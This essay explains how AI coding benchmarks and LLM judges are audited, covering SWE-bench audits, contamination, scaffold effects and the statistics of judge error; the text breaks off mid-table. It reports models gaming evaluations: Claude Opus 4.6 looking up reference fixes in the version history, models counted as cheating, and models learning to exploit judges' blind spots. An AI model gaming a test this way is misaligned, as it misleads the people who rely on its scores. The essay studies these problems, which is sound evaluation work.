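The sample doesn't have to be large. If an auditor reviews 60 random items from a large benchmark and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the items are faulty. If 5% were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound items would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

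Running a trivial agent takes even less effort and can expose serious faults. A 2025 paper on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist examined popular benchmarks and found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. Some of those tasks contain requests that the agent should refuse. The grader checked whether the booking records ended up as they should, and a refusal should leave them unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed. The paper also found that SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had too few tests to catch some incorrect fixes. It estimated that faults like these can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

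### How SWE-bench became SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) resembles the invented programming case but uses real software. It contains bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the change a programmer made to fix the bug. A model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set failed before the human fix and passed after it. The other set passed both times, and shows whether the model has broken anything else.

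Programmers had written these tests to check one particular fix, which caused problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a bug report that a setting called "copy" had no effect. To pass, a model had to add a warning that the setting was obsolete, using the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to review 1,699 items from SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 items that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then rated each item from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI discarded an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported some other major problem. This removed 68.3% of the items and left about 539, of which OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

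The rule was deliberately strict. If each developer independently rejected 10% of sound items by mistake, the rule would have removed 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the sound items. The 68.3% figure therefore probably overstates the share of bad items, but OpenAI cared more about getting 500 good items than about counting the rest accurately.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified set. The review might only have removed hard items, so OpenAI compared scores within groups of items that its reviewers expected to take a similar time to solve. Scores rose within these groups too, which suggests that the review had removed impossible items and not just hard ones. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because a group such as "15 minutes to an hour" can still contain easier and harder items.

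### The audit of February 2026

By June 2025 people outside OpenAI had begun to check its work. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 items that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard could solve. They examined 40 of these and, despite being deliberately strict, judged 14 faulty. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which they called relatively low.

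OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a much worse result. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or faults in the items. It selected the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

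They found faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so any fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such item came from a change that had fixed three bugs, and its tests checked all three although its description covered only one. The remaining seven had assorted faults.

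The audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in 82 of the 138 items it examined. That is 59.4% of the audited items, but 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the engineers were right about those 82, then 16.4% is a lower bound, because the audit did not cover the other 362 items. If 5% of those were also faulty, the total would be about 100 items, or 20%.

Brand and Denain found faults in 35% of the hard items they examined, while OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of those it examined, and this gap is still surprising. The selections differed, but I doubt that explains the whole gap, since Brand and Denain took the items that seemed hardest. The number of reviewers may also matter, because more reviewers per item will usually find more faults.

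### What an audit of failures can't find

OpenAI chose its 138 items because a strong model often failed them. Its audit therefore mostly missed items whose tests accept bad fixes, because models pass those items. The checker who read only the 20 failures in the programming case had the same problem.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers part of what OpenAI left out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They worked on three of the 12 projects, and those three account for 95 of the 500 items. METR asked the maintainers whether they would accept fixes that the grader had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. Not every rejection is a grading error, because a maintainer may reject a working fix for its style. A human contributor would also normally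 get the chance to revise a rejected fix. But a company would be wrong to read "passed" as "ready to use", and no audit of failures could reveal that mistake.

Later scores are also hard to reconcile with the audit. If all 82 faulty items were impossible, no model could score above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. On *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026. On 500 items that is 485 passes, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty items.

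OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Some of those tasks may be less broken than the engineers thought, and a good model might guess an unstated name from the project's naming conventions. The model may also have already seen the answers. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

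### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, made this benchmark. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts rewrote unclear bug reports instead of discarding them, added a list of requirements to each task, and checked the tests. OpenAI had looked for signs that models had memorised the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found fewer than in the Verified set, but it reported no comparable check of the tests.

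*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark, which an outsider did within a day with help from Claude. The most common problem was that the tests barely checked what the task asked for. In one case, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. Another task's tests could be passed only with a wrong answer, because the project's own programmers had made a mistake and corrected it only later. A commenter later reported that 15–24% of the full set was unsolvable, and that the benchmark's maintainers hadn't replied when told.

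OpenAI's own audit followed in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two reviews of those 286 followed:

| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
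| Five software engineers for each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of OpenAI's examples, a task whose description specified one space while the hidden test required two.

The other 445 tasks got no deeper review, so these percentages also leave out any broken tasks the filter missed. If 5% of the 445 were broken, the engineers' count would rise from 249 to about 271, or 37%.

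### Who checked OpenAI's audits

Nobody seems to have repeated either of the 2026 audits item by item. Both articles give totals and a few examples, which isn't enough for an outsider to recheck the 82 or the 249. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI published its reviewers' labels for every item along with their instructions.

Independent evidence indicates that SWE-Bench Pro has serious faults, though much of it comes from interested parties. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark. It ran ten model configurations three times on each task and had an LLM judge decide whether each fix worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, SWE-Bench Pro's grader rejected 24% of correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30%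 of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* claims that the company's LLM judge had already flagged evidence of these flaws, but a claim made after the event is weaker evidence than a post published at the time.

People can easily misread such error rates. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by a company that sells access to models, adds Datacurve's two figures together and concludes that the grader got about a third of attempts wrong. But 24% is a share of the correct fixes and 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, so the overall error rate has to lie between the two. If a model really solves a share t of the tasks, its expected score is

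0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t.

A model that solves 80% of the tasks would score 62.5%, and one that solves 60% would score 49%. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 13.5. These figures hold only if the grader makes the same errors for every model and Datacurve's judge is right.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding tool, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. When the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, the tool overtook one of Anthropic's. This is a reason to want the item labels published, but not to think the audit was wrong, because the LessWrong post had described similar faults months earlier.

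Scale published a second version in September with 642 tasks. According to Morph, Scale reports that the reference solutions pass all 642. This rules out tasks that nobody could pass, but it is weak evidence that the tests aren't too narrow, because the reference solution has whatever details those tests require. The fix containing "get_annotation" would also have passed. A stronger check would be to test whether the grader accepts correct fixes from programmers who had never seen the reference.

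### Finding faulty items without reading them all

Human review is slow, and few people can do it on the hardest benchmarks. FrontierMath's mathematics problems can take specialists days. Experts wrote them, but in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and included a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Statistics can help auditors decide which items to read first. Suppose five models have total scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If the best three pass an item and the other two fail, as one would expect on a sound item, the correlation between passing the item and total score is 0.87. If only the two weakest models pass, the correlation is −0.87, and an auditor should suspect that the answer key is wrong.

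Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed this idea across nine benchmarks. They assumed that a model's average score summarises how good it is, worked out from this the range in which a sound question's statistics should fall, and sent questions outside that range to experts. The experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

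That figure is the method's precision, the share of flagged items that are actually faulty, and it doesn't show how many faults the method misses. An item that every model fails has no correlation with anything, so this kind of screening can miss a wrong answer key on a very hard problem, although an audit of failures would find it. Sound items can also look odd, for example because they test a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't cover.

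Language models can now do some of the reading that an audit requires. In OpenAI's July audit, the agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so the agents missed at least 49, or 20%, of those the engineers found. The agents were worst at spotting tests that let incomplete fixes through. They gave this as the fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers chose it as the most common fault in 9.4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side, because the engineers could read the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. Still, it suggests that agents are useful for finding faults, but that a clean report from them is only weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

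### Leaked answers

A sound test question stops measuring ability once the model has already learned the answer. Researchers call this contamination when the answer was in the training data. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, changing its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the human-written fix, so a separate model checked that its questions hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identification number.

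This proves that the models had seen some of the items, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. A failure to extract an answer would prove even less, since a model may use information it can't reproduce.

Answers can also leak during the test. According to Morph, the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro came with the project's full version history, which included the fix. Programmers may consult a project's history in real work, but it wouldn't already contain the change they had been asked to write. In a March 2026 report, a user of a scaffold called mini-swe-agent found that Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fix in 21 of 100 tasks. An older scaffold hid the history from file listings, so nothing showed the model that it was there. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that when Cursor, a maker of coding tools, blocked the sources of answers and reran Claude Opus 4.8, the model's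 score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Leaks like this distort rankings more than a grader that is equally harsh on every model. Datacurve marked two Claude models as having cheated on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but didn't flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

Evaluators can also look for leaks by comparing scores on public and secret tasks. Scale keeps 276 tasks from private companies' software secret, and Morph lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on the public tasks but 23.4% on the private ones. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped much less, from 51.9% to 47.1%. The older model may have memorised more, but these scores can't establish that, because the private tasks may be harder and Scale ran the two models with different scaffolds.

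### How settings and scoring rules change the result

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. The scores in each row of this table belong to the same model on the same benchmark:

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% (an early scaffold) | 28.3% (CodeR) |
| GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
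| DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified | 33% (Epoch's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) |
| GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-Bench Pro | 41.0% (run by Scale) | 56.4% (OpenAI's own scaffold) |

Brand and Denain, who collected several of these figures, noticed that some models often failed to use the tools in Epoch's software, and that each such failure ended the attempt. A model may therefore score low only because the tools are unfamiliar. An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it, because a host may cut long answers short or run a compressed version of the model.

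Minor settings can also distort scores without anyone noticing. Morph describes a fault in SWE-Bench Pro's software, which stopped waiting for test suites after 60 seconds and recorded a failure without an error message. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, some models had 50 turns to finish a task and others had 250. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of 500 items that work on Epoch's computers. A model that passes 400 of them would score 82.6%, but it would score 80% on the full set if it failed the other 16.

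ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the higher score is a better measure of what Astra can do with good tools.

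Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheated. In June 2026, METR gave three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted such attempts. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.) In the programming case, suppose the model copied the answer in 10 of its 80 passes. Its score is 80% if the developer lets them stand, 70% if they count as failures, and 70 out of 90, or about 78%, if the developer drops those items. Counting them as failures is right for measuring how often the model did the work as asked, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to work out the answers it copied. The developer can avoid having to choose by publishing all three figures.

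### Should evaluators release results for each item?

Many of these checks were possible only because somebody had published more than a total score. METR's maintainers reviewed fixes from test runs that Epoch had already carried out. Statistical screening requires a record of which model passed which item. If Vals AI's results for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's list of 82 faulty items were both public, anyone could quickly check which of the 82 the model had passed and read its fixes to see how.

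Publishing a test can spoil it, though, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI suggests putting benchmarks behind passwords and filtering training data for canary strings, which are distinctive text that developers add to a benchmark so they can find and remove copies of it. Both measures depend on other developers' cooperation.

A table of passes and failures that identifies the questions only by number reveals far less than the questions themselves. It would be enough for the statistical screening and most of the arithmetic above, but it isn't completely safe. Morph reports that someone who had submitted a score of 570 out of 731 on SWE-Bench Pro later asked Scale not to publish it, partly because seven of the fixes had been written after earlier failures on the same tasks. Anyone who can submit repeatedly and see which items failed can raise a score this way, even if the system being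 tested is no more capable. Evaluators could limit the number of submissions, or release the table only after a round of testing has closed.

Transcripts are harder to share, because they usually contain the question and often the answer. For a secret benchmark, the evaluators could publish transcripts for a small random sample of items and then replace those items. If the benchmark had 1,000 items, publishing transcripts for 60 would mean replacing 6% of them, and outsiders could make the same calculation as the auditor who found no faults in 60 draws.

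## Checking graders against human judgement

An auditor can test a code-grading program on solutions known to be good or bad. Summaries, advice and comments on code usually have no answer key, so evaluators often use an LLM judge to mark them. To find out how far to trust the judge, they compare a sample of its marks with marks from people.

### The table of agreements and errors

Suppose the developer in the programming case also uses an LLM judge to decide whether the repairs are readable enough for a colleague to maintain. The developer picks 200 repairs at random and asks an experienced programmer to label each one without seeing the judge's marks.

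| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer says good | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Programmer says bad | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The true-pass rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 152/160, or 95%. The true-fail rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 16/40, or 40%. (The abbreviations stand for "true positive rate" and "true negative rate".)

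Judge and programmer agree on 168 of the 200 repairs, or 84%. That sounds respectable, but a judge that passed everything would agree with her on 80%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The programmer passes 80% of the repairs and the judge 88%, so they would agree by chance on 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.728 of them. Their actual agreement is 0.84, which gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728), or about 0.41, compared with 0 for a judge that passes everything.

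Kappa still depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. If the same judge graded 100 good repairs and 100 bad ones, agreement would drop to 67.5% and kappa to 0.35, even though TPR and TNR would stay at 95% and 40%. Those two rates therefore describe the judge better than any single figure.

### Judges that accept almost everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured both rates on a similar task. They had 14 language models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, to help the students find their mistakes. Each model then marked the comments of all 14 as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of those six sets.

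Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but failed fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, failing 53.5% of them, but it also passed the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

Overall agreement hides this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 would agree with the experts on about 91% of the comments, and a judge that passed every comment would agree on 92.5%.

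Majority voting didn't solve the problem, since the majority rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four of the 14 judges rejected it raised this to 30.9%. The resulting estimates of the share of valid comments came within 2.8 percentage points of the experts' figures. That margin probably understates the method's error, because Jain and colleagues needed the experts' labels to choose four as the threshold.

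Judges could also be too strict. The experts found 92.8% of one model's comments valid, while the judges' estimates for it ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the largest error was an underestimate. The study covers only one task and judges from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, and evaluators should measure the rates of the judge they use.

### Working back to the true pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 90% of a new model's outputs. If t is the share that are really good, the judge passes some outputs correctly and others by mistake:

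observed rate = t × TPR + (1 − t) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for t gives the correction formula:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, the true rate is 0.15/0.21, or about 71%. The table shows how this result changes with slightly different rates for the judge, and with a much better judge.

| TPR | TNR | True rate if the judge passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
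| 0.96 | 0.20 | 62.5% |
| 0.96 | 0.25 | 71.4% |
| 0.96 | 0.30 | 76.9% |
| 0.94 | 0.25 | 78.9% |
| 0.98 | 0.25 | 65.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 93.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 94.4% |

A five-point change in TNR moves the estimate by six to nine points for the weak judge, while even a ten-point change hardly matters for the good one. The difference comes from the divisor, TPR + TNR − 1. When the divisor is only 0.21, any error in the numerator is multiplied by almost five.

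Estimating TNR to within five points takes many human labels when bad outputs are rare. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, 200 random labels will include about 15 bad ones. Suppose the judge correctly marks four of those 15 as bad. A 95% interval for its TNR then runs from about 11% to 52%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 14% to nearly 88%. With a judge this weak, the result depends on those 15 hand-labelled outputs, even if the judge has marked 10,000.

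The formula also assumes that the judge's rates are the same for the new model as for the models whose outputs people labelled. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption. A more capable model may make subtler mistakes, which the judge would miss more often. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers also use judges' verdicts in training. A model trained this way may well learn to make the mistakes that the judge misses. Occasionally the corrected rate is impossible, which shows that at least one of the figures is inaccurate. For example, if the judge with rates of 0.96 and 0.25 passed 97% of outputs, the corrected rate would be 105%.

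Jain and colleagues built a fuller version of the correction, which estimates all the judges' rates and all the models' quality together. When they anchored it to human labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points, worse than a majority vote. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines instead treat the judge's marks as the truth or apply rough fixes such as combining several prompts.

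### Ranking models that are close together

A biased judge can still rank models correctly if it favours them all equally, so developers of automatic evaluators usually report how closely the evaluators' rankings match human rankings.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, checked eight popular evaluators against Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. They calculated Kendall's tau for all pairs of models, then for only the pairs whose scores differed by less than a typical reported improvement. That margin was 0.5 points for MT-bench and 2 points for the others in this table.

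| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |
| MT-bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.196 means that the evaluator and the users put about 60% of the pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

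Even a perfect judge would show some of this drop, because users' votes are noisy too and the human ranking of two nearly equal models may be due to chance. Whatever the cause, a two-point gain on AlpacaEval is poor evidence that a model has improved. Xu and colleagues report that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a way of training models on people's choices, rely on AlpacaEval alone.

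Part of the problem comes from the design of the evaluators rather than from the judges. AlpacaEval compares every model's answers with those of one fixed reference model. Xu and colleagues applied the same design to human votes by keeping only the votes that involved a given reference model. They tried ten reference models, and none of the resulting rankings had a tau above 0.6 with Chatbot Arena's own ranking. WildBench, which averages over three reference models, did better on close pairs (0.455) than any of the three alone (0 at best), but at three times the cost.

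A grader's rankings can also match human rankings closely even when it marks individual answers poorly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites work on conversational systems in which the rankings matched perfectly, but agreement on individual labels was between 0.12 and 0.61.

Judges are least trustworthy when the models they rank are more capable than they are. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a ranking can reverse the true order. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two better models get the same 80 right plus some others, for totals of 85 and 95. If the judge's answers serve as the key, the weaker model scores 95, because it matches the judge on those 80 and on the 15 questions that both get wrong. The stronger model shares only 5 wrong answers with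 the judge, so it scores 85.

A judge that usually agrees with the true labels can still rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of a model's outputs, it can overstate or understate that model's score by as much as 1 − r. At 85% agreement, the judge's ranking of two models is certain to be right only if they are more than 30 points apart. For models two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

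### How many human labels a judge can save

If evaluators have people label some outputs of the model under test, they can remove a judge's bias without assuming that its rates carry over from other models. They subtract the human pass rate on the labelled outputs from the judge's, then subtract the result from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs. In the readability example, the programmer passed 80% of the labelled repairs and the judge passed 88%, so the judge's rate was 8 points too high. If the judge passes 90% of another 10,000 repairs, the corrected estimate is 82%.

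This method is called prediction-powered inference. It is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge adds little precision. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with the best weighting, n human labels plus any number of judge's marks are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. In the readability example ρ is 0.43, so the 200 labels are worth at most about 246.

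Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The labels then count at most double, which means that the judge can at best halve the number needed. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every output is either right or wrong, and the judge either passes or fails it.
- The labelled outputs are an independent random sample.
- The estimate has to be right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, and it can't use information about which prompts the judge handles well.
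- The judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

A judge that passes everything agrees with the true labels as often as the model is right, so the last assumption covers judges that agree no more often than that. Some of these judges are still useful. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge fails all the bad outputs and an equal number of good ones. Its agreement is 90%, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 labels are worth up to 180. A judge with the rates that Jain and colleagues typically found is far less helpful. With a TPR of 0.96, a TNR of 0.25 and 7.5% bad outputs, ρ² is 0.06, and 100 labels are worth about 106.

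Dorner and colleagues found in experiments on a multiple-choice benchmark and on MT-bench that the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat, but the gain still did not exceed a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

The theorem still allows judges to be useful where checking is much easier than doing the task. In a more general version, a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could make each label count for up to eight labels. Jain and colleagues' method needs no labels for the new model, so it seems to exceed the theorem's limit. It does without them only by assuming that the judge's rates carry over from older models, and its estimate is biased if they don't.

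Halving the cost of labelling is worthwhile, but it is far from replacing the labellers. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, observe that checking an LLM judge against human judgements incurs the cost that the judge was meant to avoid.

### When the human labels are in doubt

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, citing a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text. The review found that researchers often gave annotators vague instructions and defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all.

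Chehbouni and colleagues also looked at how three papers on LLM judges used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each for fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition. One of the three papers gave the judge no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the third added "disfluency", a speech disorder. The scales also varied, from 1–3 to 1–100. A high correlation with the human ratings would show that the judge ordered the summaries much as people had, but not that it applied the same criterion.

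Clear instructions don't remove disagreement among experts. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, argues that human evaluation is the best method for open-ended tasks but concedes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Individual graders can also change their criteria as they grade.

A few wrong labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 185 of 200 outputs are good and 15 are bad, and the judge passes all the good ones and fails 12 of the bad ones, so its TNR is 80%. If an expert mislabels nine of the good outputs as bad, there appear to be 24 bad outputs, of which the judge failed 12, and its measured TNR is 50%. Such mistakes may have lowered the rates that Jain and colleagues report, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. To bring a true TNR of 80% down to 25%, more than two thirds of the experts' "invalid" labels would have to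 be wrong.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines ratings for which more than one answer is defensible. Suppose a code repair is short but relies on an obscure trick. Every programmer might think that "readable" and "not readable" are both reasonable labels, but 90% might pick "readable" if they had to choose. A judge that picks "not readable" would then be marked wrong, even though every programmer finds its answer reasonable.

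Guerdan and colleagues separate three reasons why people's ratings differ: raters interpret the item differently, make slips, or have to choose between options they find equally acceptable. A majority label mixes all three. They propose asking raters for every option they consider reasonable. In their experiment, five commercial models judged whether texts were toxic, and the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by theirs. The result comes from one dataset, and the size of the gap depends on accepting their view of what a good judge should do. Still, that view seems more sensible than penalising a judge for disagreeing with a rater's arbitrary choice between acceptable options.

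Once all the reasonable answers are collected, someone still has to decide how to use them. A text might count as toxic once a certain number of raters find "toxic" a reasonable answer, and Guerdan and colleagues treat the choice of that number as a policy decision. The correction formula requires a similar decision, because TPR and TNR are defined only once every output is classed as good or bad. If 150 of 200 repairs are clearly readable, 30 clearly aren't, and 20 could go either way, the developer could report that between 75% and 85% are readable.

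Tuning a judge on the labels that later test it can also inflate its measured agreement with people. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the judge's instructions on the same 100 labelled outputs, and each version really agrees with people 80% of the time. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best version will show about 87% agreement. Testing that version on labels that nobody used to choose the instructions would expose the difference.

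Labels presented as human judgement may also depend partly on a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality items, and a model calibrated on those experts labelled the other 39. The paper states that most of the agreement it measures is with that model. Dietz and colleagues warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust an LLM judge's labels too readily to check them properly. Programmers are therefore a much weaker check on the judge if they see its mark before giving their own.

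### Is LLM judging circular?

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that using one language model to judge another is inherently circular, and that neither better models nor calibration can fix this. The paper concerns systems that treat an unsupported claim as well supported merely because it has passed through a trusted channel, such as a software tool.

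Romanchuk and Bondar assume that the system treats the outputs of models and tools as claims of the same type, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets claims written by language models influence which other claims it accepts. Suppose a model outputs the claim that a repair is safe and calls a "safety expert" tool, which is really a second model. If the second model outputs the same claim, the system records it as an observation supporting the first, even though nobody has run the code or looked at anything new. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that claims of this type end up certifying each other, however capable the second model is.

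This is a fair description of a bad design, but "circular" is too strong a word for judging in general. The second model could have disagreed, and it might have noticed a real fault. Its approval is worth less, though, if it tends to miss the faults that the first model produces.

Dietz and colleagues measured what happens when a judge and the system it scores share faults. They took search systems entered in a 2024 competition and reordered their results with Umbrela, an LLM judge. Human assessors found the reordered results better. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered systems, it disagreed with the human assessors about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on Umbrela's judgements but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones.

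Romanchuk and Bondar offer a way out of this circle by distinguishing three kinds of tool: those that observe the world, such as sensors and database queries; those that compute something from observations; and those that generate new claims, such as language models. Only the first two kinds may supply observations. An executable test breaks the circle because it involves no model's opinion. For example, it can run a repaired program on 3, 1, 2 and compare the result with 1, 2, 3. The test breaks the circle less completely if the same model wrote both the program and the test, because one misunderstanding of the task could then spoil both.

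Human labels from outside the system also remove the circularity, so calibration can do more than Romanchuk and Bondar allow. Jain and colleagues' error fell from 15.8 points to 1.2 as they added human labels, with the same judges throughout. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of LLM judges, used a small language model for some of its scoring. No human audited those decisions, so the paper takes the more modest precaution of directing readers to the results that don't depend on that model.

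The developer can use executable tests to check whether the repairs work, but not whether a colleague would find them readable. To check readability, it needs programmers to label the repairs, including enough bad ones to measure how often the judge wrongly approves them.

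## Checking evaluators by agreement and by planted faults

Sometimes nobody can label the repairs, either because experts cost too much or because no one available understands the model's work well enough to judge it. A developer can then check whether several graders contradict each other, or plant faults in test cases and see which ones a grader finds.

### Contradictions between graders

A developer who doesn't trust an LLM judge might have a second model monitor it, then a third monitor the second. To ease the problem of infinite monitoring chains, Corrada-Emmanuel proposes comparing the judges with each other. If two judges give the same answer different marks, at least one of them must be wrong, even without an answer key. He extends this reasoning to detect when at least one judge falls below a minimum standard, such as being right about more than half of the good answers and more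 than half of the bad ones.

Suppose two graders mark the same ten answers. The lenient one passes nine and fails one, while the strict one passes two and fails eight. Nobody knows how many of the ten are good, but it has to be a number from 0 to 10:

| Good answers in the key | Lenient grader on the bad answers | Strict grader on the good answers | Who must fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | At best 1 of 7 | Could be right on more than half | Lenient |
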